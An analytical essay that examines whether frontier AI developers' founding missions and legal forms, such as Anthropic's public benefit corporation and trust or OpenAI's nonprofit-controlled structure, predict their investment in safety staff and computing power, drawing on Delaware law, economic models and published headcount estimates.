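# Do founding mission and legal form predict how much frontier AI developers invest in safety?

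## Which developers have a safety mission or a special legal form

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. About ten exist, in the United States, China and Europe. Some of their founders feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and wanted to build it carefully, while others wanted to sell products or speed up science. Most of the companies are ordinary for-profit businesses, but Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose charters name a benefit to the public. A nonprofit controls OpenAI.

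Developers rarely publish how much they spend on safety, and outsiders cannot count how many chips run safety experiments. A company's legal form, however, is public. If founding mission or legal form predicted safety spending, a regulator, a customer or an engineer weighing a job offer could use that information to estimate it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine developers on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The reviewers found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassure the public in ways that do not match their companies' commercial conduct. They called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Founding missions are also stated commitments, so they may be unreliable in the same way.

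### Mission, legal form and control

A company's founding mission is the purpose its founders stated at the start. We mainly look at whether that purpose centred on catastrophic risk from AI. Its legal form covers both its type of legal entity and who controls its board. A company can have a lofty mission and an ordinary legal form. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, but the words had no legal force, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

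In a conventional corporation, stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. Companies also often pay directors partly in shares. According to an analysis in Lawfare, managers still have considerable room to spend on safety because courts defer to directors' reasonable decisions under the business judgment rule, but a range of norms and practices pushes managers towards profit.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) also has stockholders and can list on an exchange, but its directors must weigh more than stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes a duty to balance those interests with the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects and the public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced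 AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. How tightly such a duty binds directors is a legal question, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account of its governance, acknowledges that PBC status lets directors consider the public without making them accountable to it.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) form is not specific to AI. Warby Parker, which sells glasses, and the insurer Lemonade were among the few PBCs with publicly traded shares before this year's listings. The form's relevance to safety depends on the purpose a company writes into its charter, and the company has wide latitude in how it measures its success at that purpose.

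A nonprofit may not distribute profits to private owners, but it can hold the power to appoint the board of a company that does. In the leading case, OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation held only 26% of the equity, slightly less than Microsoft. The Foundation's power comes from special voting rights. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that it would keep control of the board even if it sold its whole stake.

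It is less clear how independent this control is in practice. At the time of the restructuring, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company they were meant to oversee. The *November update* from the campaign Not For Private Gain also describes the Foundation's powers a little more narrowly than OpenAI does, stating that the Foundation has the sole right to hire the company's directors but shares the right to fire them.

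No nonprofit owns or controls Anthropic, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board.

### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment means the staff, computing power and money that a developer devotes to making its AI systems safe. One developer can invest more in safety than another in total but devote a smaller share of its resources to it. For example, a company with 5,000 employees, 150 of whom work full time on safety, would have three times as many safety staff as a company with 500 employees and 50 safety staff. But safety staff would make up 3% of its employees, compared with 10% at the smaller company.

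Counting only researchers instead of all employees can reverse the result again. Suppose the large company has 1,000 researchers, with the rest of its staff being salespeople, lawyers and product engineers, while 400 of the small company's 500 employees do research. The large company's share is then 15% and the small one's 12.5%. The share of all employees better reflects the priorities of the whole business, while the share of researchers better reflects the balance between making models more capable and making them safe.

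Computing power raises the same difficulty. If a developer uses 40% of its computing power for research and 10% of that research computing for safety, it devotes 4% of its total computing power to safety. A reported safety share therefore means little unless the company says what total it is a share of. Safety work is also hard to separate from product work, because teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests counts as both when the company sells that model to businesses.

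### Where the companies stand

The table lists founding mission and legal form separately, with legal forms as of the start of December 2026. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

| Developer | Founding mission | Current legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Centred on risk from advanced AI | PBC, listed on Nasdaq; a trust can elect most of the board |
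| OpenAI | Safe and broadly beneficial AGI | PBC under nonprofit control |
| Google DeepMind | Building AGI; founders voiced concern about its risks | Conventional; part of Google |
| Meta | Social networking; no AI risk mission | Conventional; listed |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Scientific discovery; role of risk concern open to dispute | Conventional; part of SpaceX |
| Mistral | AI models and products; no risk mission | For-profit company, France |
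| DeepSeek | AI research; no risk mission | For-profit company, China |
| Z.ai | AI models and products; no risk mission | For-profit company, China |
| Alibaba Cloud | Cloud computing; no risk mission | For-profit company, China; part of Alibaba |

American categories fit the French and Chinese companies only loosely. In its evidence sheets, the Future of Life Institute describes DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud simply as for-profit companies, as it does Meta and Google DeepMind.

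Several of the American entries are recent. Anthropic listed in November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion in the largest offering on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and it kept its PBC status. The Foundation still controls OpenAI, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) confirmed on December 4. xAI became SpaceXAI in July, five months after merging with Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. SpaceX, the parent, describes itself on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as a Texas corporation that Musk controls. It names no public benefit there, whereas Anthropic set out its own on the cover of its filing. These entries may change. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to list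 in 2027 and describes talks about merging SpaceX with the carmaker Tesla.

Three companies are more informative than the rest, because in each of them mission and form come apart.

Google DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 as DeepMind, an independent company. Co-founder Shane Legg said in a 2011 interview that he considered AI the number one risk of the century. The company has nonetheless been part of a conventional corporation for most of its history. If it invests in safety about as much as Anthropic and OpenAI do, a developer evidently does not need a special legal form to invest that much.

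OpenAI has changed its legal form twice and says its mission has stayed the same, so its safety investment can be compared across forms. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and is now a nonprofit that controls a public benefit corporation. If safety investment changed after a change of form, the cause could not be a change in the stated mission, but it could be commercial pressure, which grew over the same years.

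The third case, xAI, became a benefit corporation and later dropped that status. Musk incorporated it in Nevada in March 2023 as a standard for-profit company, and in April it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's counterpart to the PBC. Nevada law then required it to publish a yearly report on its public impact, as The Decoder noted when the filing came to light. In May 2024 xAI amended its charter again to end its benefit status, and did not announce the change. A year later, Fortune (2025) and a 2025 evidence sheet from the Future of Life Institute still counted xAI among the public benefit corporations, and xAI was still describing itself that way in court. Legal form is therefore a less reliable signal in practice, whether or not it changes behaviour, because public descriptions of it can be out of date.

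### Who counts as mission-founded

The hardest judgment is whether xAI was founded out of concern about risk. Musk had helped to found OpenAI and warned about AI for years. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. But the company's formal purposes show little sign of that concern. In its amended charter, xAI promised "a material positive impact on society and the environment", wording that would suit almost any benefit corporation. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 sheet lists its registered purpose as advancing scientific discovery and understanding the universe. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure* contrasted xAI with Anthropic, whose stated aim was "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" AI.

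xAI's founding purpose should be judged by what its founders said at the time. On that basis, xAI most naturally belongs with the companies that had an aim other than safety. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence in 2026 of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but using later conduct to classify the company would assume the link between mission and investment that needs testing.

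The case for classing DeepMind differently from Musk's company is narrow. DeepMind's early slogan was about solving intelligence, and the evidence that its founders were concerned about safety comes from what they said, much as it does with Musk. But DeepMind's founders also asked Google for an ethics board when they sold the company, so their concern shaped at least one formal term of the sale. A reader could reasonably apply a stricter or looser standard to both companies.

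OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", emphasizes benefits more than danger. But its founders chose a nonprofit in order to develop safe AGI free of profit incentives. OpenAI later promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project in the late stages of AGI development, which suggests that it saw danger in a race.

Anthropic is the clearest case among the nine developers. Its 2021 investment documents included an early version of its trust, and in 2023 the company listed "fundamental threats to humanity" among the possible effects of AI. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company now plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, so that it sounds like a normal business to investors. If so, Anthropic's founding mission may be a poor description of its current one.

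### Why nine companies cannot settle the question

Anthropic and OpenAI have both a safety mission and a special legal form, Google DeepMind has only the mission, and the other six developers have neither. No company now has a special legal form without the mission, so any attempt to separate the two effects depends on DeepMind. The estimated effect of mission would be DeepMind's safety staff share minus the average of the six, and the estimated effect of legal form would be the average of Anthropic and OpenAI minus DeepMind's share. Anything unusual about DeepMind, such as Google's money, would distort both estimates, so the question could not be answered statistically even if every developer published its safety staff share.

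A hypothetical example shows how fragile this is. If safety shares averaged 8% at Anthropic and OpenAI, 6% at DeepMind, and 2% at the other six developers, with xAI at 1%, mission would appear to add four percentage points and legal form two. But xAI's label is disputed. If it were counted as mission-founded, DeepMind and xAI would average 3.5% and the remaining five developers 2.2%. Legal form would then appear to matter more than mission, adding 4.5 points compared with 1.3. Including smaller laboratories such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab would bring the count to eleven but barely reduce the problem.

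Real data would also be less complete for developers without a safety mission. Five of the nine developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey on their safety practices. All three companies with a safety mission replied, and the four that didn't all lack one. Those four may invest little in safety, or they may just disclose less. The effect of mission is also hard to separate from that of country, because three of the six companies without a safety mission are Chinese, and the institute's reviewers attribute those companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation.

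Finally, the companies are not independent of one another. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Paul Christiano led alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at OpenAI until 2021 and later served as one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. In 2026 he joined the board that controls OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation. People who move between companies bring their methods and expectations with them. If a practice spreads from a company with a safety mission to conventional rivals, the gap between the two groups shrinks, and a comparison between them will understate the mission's effect.

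## What the law and economic theory predict

With only nine developers to compare, it helps to know what each explanation predicts before looking at the numbers. Delaware law governs Anthropic and OpenAI Group, the two companies with a special legal form. On its own, that law lets their directors spend heavily on safety or hardly at all, but each company has added its own controls. Economic theory gives reasons why a developer with a safety mission might invest more in safety than others, and why competition might reduce that difference over time.

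### What Delaware asks of a public benefit corporation

A Delaware company becomes a PBC by naming at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people or interests other than the stockholders. Making AI less dangerous easily fits that definition.

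Section 365 contains the balancing duty that Anthropic describes in its prospectus, but doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest. A board could comply whether it gave 1% or 30% of the company's computing power to safety. Directors meet the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to members of the public under these provisions, so a person harmed by an AI system cannot sue them for neglecting the public benefit. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

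Directors also run little personal risk. A Delaware company cannot excuse its directors from paying damages for bad faith or disloyalty, but a director with no conflict of interest who fails to balance properly has committed neither, unless the charter provides otherwise. Owning stock is not by itself a conflict, so directors with large shareholdings can vote on a safety budget.

At least every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit. The statement must cover the board's objectives, the standards the board uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. Because the board picks the standards, it could count published safety papers and never disclose how many people work on safety. The company need not make the statement public unless its charter or bylaws require it.

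Only stockholders who own enough stock can enforce the balancing duty. The plaintiffs must together hold at least 2% of the shares in an unlisted PBC, or the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares in a listed one. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before Anthropic's listing, 2% would have been $30 billion, so going public cut the stake needed for a suit by a factor of 15,000. Ordinary Delaware corporations have no minimum holding for suits that stockholders bring on the company's behalf, as Open Casebook notes. In that respect, a PBC's directors are better protected than an ordinary corporation's.

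A company can also drop PBC status easily. Until 2020, Delaware required a two-thirds vote of stockholders to do so. Now the board and a simple majority of the voting stock can approve the change, unless the company's charter makes it harder.

### One safety programme before two boards

Suppose a safety team asks for $500 million of computing power to test a new model. The tests would delay the release by two months, which would cost $700 million in sales. The directors expect the tests to save $400 million by preventing incidents, lawsuits and lost customers, so running them would cost stockholders a net $800 million.

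The board of a conventional corporation can still approve the tests. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and believed they were serving the company's interest. The directors could argue that the estimate leaves out the company's long-term reputation, or the risk that an accident would bring harsh regulation, and a court would not redo the calculation. They would face legal trouble mainly if they announced that they were adopting the programme even though it would never pay off for stockholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist because its controlling stockholders had openly put the site's community purpose above stockholder value.

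The board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can record the $800 million loss in its minutes and approve the tests because they protect other people, or it can reject them. If a stockholder sued, a court would review either decision under the same lenient standard.

The boards of a conventional company and a public benefit corporation (PBC) differ mostly in the reasons they can safely give for their decisions. Once a conventional board decides to sell control, Delaware courts expect it to seek the best price, whereas a PBC's board has a good argument for taking a lower bid from a buyer who would keep the safety programme. Much safety work doesn't need the extra legal protection of PBC status, because making a model reliable and hard to misuse also helps to sell it. PBC status alone should therefore make only a small difference to safety investment, mostly in work with no plausible business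 case.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust gets its seats

PBC status does not determine who chooses the directors, and Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill that gap. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove certain directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe its terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The Trust would start with one of five board seats and gain a second and a third as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. According to TIME, Anthropic reached the milestones early enough that the Trust was due its third seat, and so a majority, in November 2024.

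The board now has seven seats, and the Trust chooses the directors for four of them. One of those four seats fell vacant in May 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), and was still empty in late October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders, so the Trust's directors could not outvote the others during those months. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie.

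The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They can request information from the company and receive advance notice of certain major actions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes from the prospectus that they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They cannot set a safety budget, only choose directors who might approve a larger one. Israel told TIME that those directors also owe duties to stockholders.

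The trustees' expertise also matters because they have to judge who would make a good director. None of the four serving in late October came from AI safety research. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

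### How stockholders can change the Trust

The original design included what Anthropic called a failsafe, which let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow over time. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated summary of an earlier charter, puts the final threshold at 85% of the voting power, with an alternative route through the founders' stock.

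It is unclear whether stockholders can still override Anthropic's Trust. After the company amended its charter in September 2026, the writer loops found no provision in it allowing an override. The charter also required the Trust's consent to turn its share into ordinary stock. The writer presumed that the trust agreement, which was not public at the time, still allowed an override.

The listing then gave the founders more power. Anthropic issued a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Outside investors therefore cannot reach a majority, let alone 85%, without the founders. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting stock.

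Insiders also gained a check on the Trust. One of its four directors holds a "designated" seat. The board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice for that seat, or its removal of the director without alleging misconduct, and send the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage. Without that seat, the Trust controls only three of the seven board seats, so its majority depends on a director whom employees can block. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the committee.

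The founders' share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date. If the Trust affects safety investment independently of the founders, its effect should be clearest after they leave.

### What the OpenAI Foundation controls

The OpenAI Foundation has more direct power over safety than Anthropic's Trust. It appoints the company's directors, and its special Class N stock also lets it veto changes to the company's mission, a sale of the company, and the issue of most new stock that can vote for directors. The Foundation's board can give up the Class N stock.

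The attorneys general of Delaware and California strengthened these powers in October 2025, when OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring. They had a say because OpenAI began as a charity. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California supervises charitable assets held in the state. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, gives the fullest list of terms.

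The most important condition requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Delaware's standard PBC law contains no such mandate. If the board faced the proposal for $500 million of tests, it could not refuse because of the $800 million loss to stockholders.

How far the rule applies to budgets is unclear. A decision to release a dangerous model is plainly a safety issue, but the yearly division of computing power between safety research and training new models may not count as one, even though it largely determines how much safety research gets done. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain welcomed the rule but regretted that it does not explicitly cover other decisions where money and mission conflict, such as lobbying.

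The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can halt even a release that falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.

A less noticed term directly affects staff and computing power. It requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, models and other resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could use this power to build up its own safety oversight.

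OpenAI must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year and give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of mission or control. Senior managers must be available to meet the state's lawyers every quarter. Anthropic's Trust has no comparable public enforcer.

The arrangement has several weak points. The conditions do little to separate the two overlapping boards, since they required only two Foundation directors to be off the company's board within a year. The other stockholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any 12 months, by a two-thirds vote. With the Foundation holding 26% of the equity, they would have needed about nine-tenths of the remaining shares, assuming one vote per share. The Foundation also receives extra shares if the company's value grows tenfold within 15 years, which Not For Private Gain fears could bias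 it towards speed. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

Neither attorney general set a minimum for safety staff, computing power or spending. The Foundation has strong powers to stop a release but weaker powers to make the company invest in safety.

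### Why mission or legal form might raise safety investment

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the classic argument for nonprofits in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), which is that they are useful when buyers cannot check what they are getting. A donor who pays a charity to feed people abroad never sees the food arrive, so a profit-seeking supplier could deliver less and keep the difference. A nonprofit has less reason to cheat because it cannot distribute the savings to owners.

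AI safety has the same problem, since customers can see whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request but not how carefully its developer tested it. If Hansmann's argument applies, legal form should matter most for work that outsiders cannot observe, such as internal testing and long-term research. The argument applies only partly to OpenAI and Anthropic because both pay their profits to stockholders. Only the people who choose their directors resemble Hansmann's nonprofit managers, and the Foundation's large stake in OpenAI complicates even that comparison.

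*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, 2005) models a worker whose effort *e* is the probability that a project succeeds and costs the worker *e*²/2. Success is worth π to the employer. It earns the worker a bonus *b* plus a personal satisfaction θ, which is larger if the worker shares the employer's mission. The worker therefore chooses *e* = *b* + θ. If the worker has no better offer elsewhere and θ is below π, the best bonus for the employer is (π − θ)/2.

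If π is 0.8 and the worker doesn't care about the mission (θ = 0), the bonus is 0.4 and effort is 0.4. If θ is 0.4, the bonus falls to 0.2 and effort rises to 0.6. A developer with a credible safety mission should therefore get more work from safety researchers for less pay than its rivals do, and hire more of them.

This mechanism depends on mission, so it could work in a conventional corporation. Legal form helps only if it convinces recruits that the mission will last. The model also implies sorting, in which safety researchers gather at the companies that share their concerns. Jan Leike, for example, joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI in May 2024, when he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Moves like this widen the gap between companies without adding safety researchers to the industry.

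Such differences might last because organisations often keep features from the period in which they were founded, as the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed in *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965). They do so because the features still work, because insiders have an interest in them, or because they face too little competition to force a change. Stinchcombe was mainly comparing industries founded in different eras, so applying his idea to individual founders extends it. If the idea does apply, a developer that started with a large safety team would still have an unusually large one years later, even under a new owner or legal form. But competition in frontier AI is intense, so one of his three reasons for persistence is missing.

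### Why competition might erase the difference

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

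If everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its safety level to just under *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Its expected payoff is then roughly *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is better for the second team whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can't set *s* any higher than that without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If neither team is ahead, the safety level falls to zero.

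This model does not include legal form, but a developer's mission could affect its enmity, *e*. A developer that would be content to see a careful rival win has an *e* close to zero, and OpenAI expresses that attitude in its charter by promising to assist such a rival. However, some founders start a company because they don't trust anyone else to build AI safely. If rivals distrust one another in this way, *e* is high, and their concern about safety makes the race more dangerous.

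The main objection is that safety work can help a company as well as slow it down. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believe that safety and commercial success go together. If customers pay for reliable models, some safety work raises a company's score. Real developers also release models repeatedly, so a two-month delay rarely means losing everything. These are good objections to the economic model's extreme results, but they don't remove the trade-off between speed and safety. Israel acknowledged to TIME that having the best model on the market is a clear economic advantage, while more testing time gives more confidence that a launch is safe.

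*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that profit-seeking can erode governance structures like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used the phrase "amoral drift" for a problem with takeovers. Suppose a company's shares are worth only $100 each because it follows a costly ethical policy. A buyer who plans to drop the policy can offer $110. Each small stockholder knows their own decision will hardly affect the outcome, so they sell, even if most would have preferred to keep the policy.

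Anthropic and OpenAI are largely protected from takeovers, but their missions can drift without one. A bidder who bought every publicly traded Anthropic share would still have less than half the votes, and the OpenAI Foundation can veto a sale of OpenAI. OpenAI's board had full legal authority when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, yet he was back within days. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors before his return. Many of those employees held valuable equity. Anthropic's founders may be harder to pressure than OpenAI's directors were, but Anthropic's employees, who can decide who fills the Trust's designated seat, also gain when the company's value rises.

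The replies are convincing about a hostile buyer but much less so about people the company cannot do without. Any drift should therefore appear in budgets and staffing well before it appears in the charter.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Comparing safety staffing with safety computing power helps distinguish the hypotheses, because a shared mission lowers the cost of hiring safety researchers but not the cost of chips. Computing power spent on safety can't be used for training or serving customers, so the safety compute share is a better test than staffing of whether leaders will give up revenue or speed.

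| Hypothesis | Safety staff share | Safety compute share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety mission attracts motivated staff | Higher at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Smaller gap, since chips cost everyone about the same |
| Legal form protects safety spending | Higher at Anthropic and OpenAI than at Google DeepMind | Same order, with a clearer gap |
| Founding choices persist | Early differences survive growth and changes of legal form | Same |
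| Racing cuts safety | Falls as rivals draw level, whatever their mission or form | Falls sooner, because chips are quicker to reassign than people |
| Profit-seeking erodes the structure | Starts high, then falls as investors and employees have more at stake | Same, and faster |

A company's share could fall because its sales force grew faster than its safety team, even if the company had not become less careful. A rising share does not rule out the racing model either, because that model concerns the precautions a company takes before release. A developer could double its safety staff and still give them less time to test each AI model.

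### Rival explanations

Even if Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest shares of staff working on safety, mission and legal form might not be the cause, because company size also affects these shares. If testing a new model takes 40 people at any company, they make up 10% of a workforce of 400 but 1% of a workforce of 4,000. Anthropic and OpenAI are much smaller than Google, Meta or Alibaba, so they could have higher shares with the same priorities. Comparing AI divisions instead of whole companies would reduce this problem.

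Differences in model capability could produce the same pattern. A model that can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons needs more testing than one that can't, and the three developers with a safety mission also build some of the most capable models. A fair comparison would match developers whose models have similar abilities, which again leaves very few companies.

A bank or hospital may pay extra for a model that behaves predictably, while someone using a free chatbot may not. A developer that sells mainly to businesses could therefore invest in safety for purely commercial reasons. If so, its safety investment should depend on who its customers are and be greatest in work they can notice.

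*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest and recommends that governments require safety measures. The European Union's AI Act already obliges providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Such rules apply whatever a company's mission or legal form. They should raise the lowest safety budgets most and so narrow the gap between companies. But differences between national rules could create gaps between companies in different countries that are unrelated to their founders or charters.

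Leaders' beliefs are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. People who fear advanced AI are likely to write a safety mission, choose an unusual legal form and hire safety researchers, so the form itself may have no effect on safety investment. Separating the two would require a company that changed its leaders but kept its legal form, or changed its form but kept its leaders. Anthropic has so far done neither. It has been a PBC from the start, and its founders still hold the controlling share.

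## Counts of safety staff

If a safety mission attracts motivated staff, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should have the highest shares of safety staff. If legal form protects safety spending, Google DeepMind should have a lower share than the other two. Checking either prediction requires each company's total workforce and its number of full-time safety workers. None of the three gave its number of safety workers when the Future of Life Institute asked in 2026, so the evidence consists of outside estimates, a few survey answers from other developers and one statement in court.

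### The 3.4% figure

The best-known estimate comes from Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short digest of the column, she counted roughly 373 full-time safety workers among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI combined, or 3.4%.

Olson called her figures a "rough estimate". According to Mentat, the counting method is undisclosed and the tally has no definition of a safety role, even though alignment research, policy, and trust and safety (policing how customers use a product) are different jobs.

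Three of the four companies have a safety mission and two have a special legal form, so an average across all four cannot show whether either one matters. Mentat also cites about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but doesn't make clear whether Olson counted them herself. If those people are part of the 373, about 170 remain for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a commentary on the column, puts the total workforce at about 4,500 at OpenAI and 1,500 at Anthropic. OpenAI's safety staff share would then be 4.4%. Anthropic's would be 8% if it had 120 of the remaining 170, but 3.3% if it had 50. The pooled figure is 3.4% in both cases, so it cannot show whether Anthropic's share is higher or lower than OpenAI's.

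### What the companies have reported

The Future of Life Institute asks for the right information in its survey. It asks each company to name its technical safety teams, separate immediate product safety from forward-looking research, and estimate each team's full-time equivalent researchers and engineers. (Two half-time employees make one full-time equivalent.) Companies should count each person once, under their main team.

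In 2026 only Z.ai gave a number for its safety staff. It reported "10+" technical staff in a Safety Center that works on product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). OpenAI named two team leaders and eight subteams and projects. Anthropic listed teams for alignment science, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), safeguards and "frontier red team" work (testing models for dangerous abilities). Meta also named its teams. The published responses include no answer from Google DeepMind.

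In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), xAI reported three safety engineers, who did both long-term research and practical work such as building safety classifiers, and one more person in product safety. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, declined to answer, citing confidentiality. In the institute's December *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), it reported 20 to 30 people.

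The apparent halving of Z.ai's safety staff between December 2025 and July 2026 may not reflect any cuts. The company's December answer covered three teams, including one for post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text. Its July answer covered only the Safety Center and gave the number as "10+", which has no upper limit.

The two companies that gave numbers in these surveys have neither a safety mission nor a special legal form. They may have been more willing to answer because a small number does less damage to a company that has never claimed to put safety first. Numbers from developers with a mission or a special form matter most for the comparison, and none of those developers gave any. xAI's count of four suggests that a developer with neither can operate with almost no safety staff, but we can't tell from it which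 of the two would have made the difference.

OpenAI's number emerged in court. During the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Zico Kolter, who has chaired the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, said that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to thevergetoday's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), a copy of The Verge's live updates. He described several groups:

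- safety systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations
- preparedness, which applies OpenAI's framework for severe risks
- alignment, which helps train models to act on human values
- model policy, which writes the specification for how models should behave
- other teams that focus on investigations

Kolter's committee role put him in a good position to know the number. But the trial was about whether OpenAI had been faithful to its mission, so the company had a reason to define safety broadly. If some of the 200 people also do other work, fewer than 200 work on safety full-time.

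### An outside estimate for four developers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Anthropic has 40 full-time technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. Its author usually looked at an organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what the post's comments call "an intuitive guess". For the large developers, the author also used research agendas and outputs. The count covers teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, such as Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations.

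Readers found the numbers surprisingly low. One believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, which would make it at least as large as Anthropic's. Another noticed that the author kept raising the estimates for past years. The 2022 version of the analysis estimated that the whole field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 version estimated more than 100. This reader argued that if the author tends to discover people years after they start, the true current number could be 50% to 100% higher than the count.

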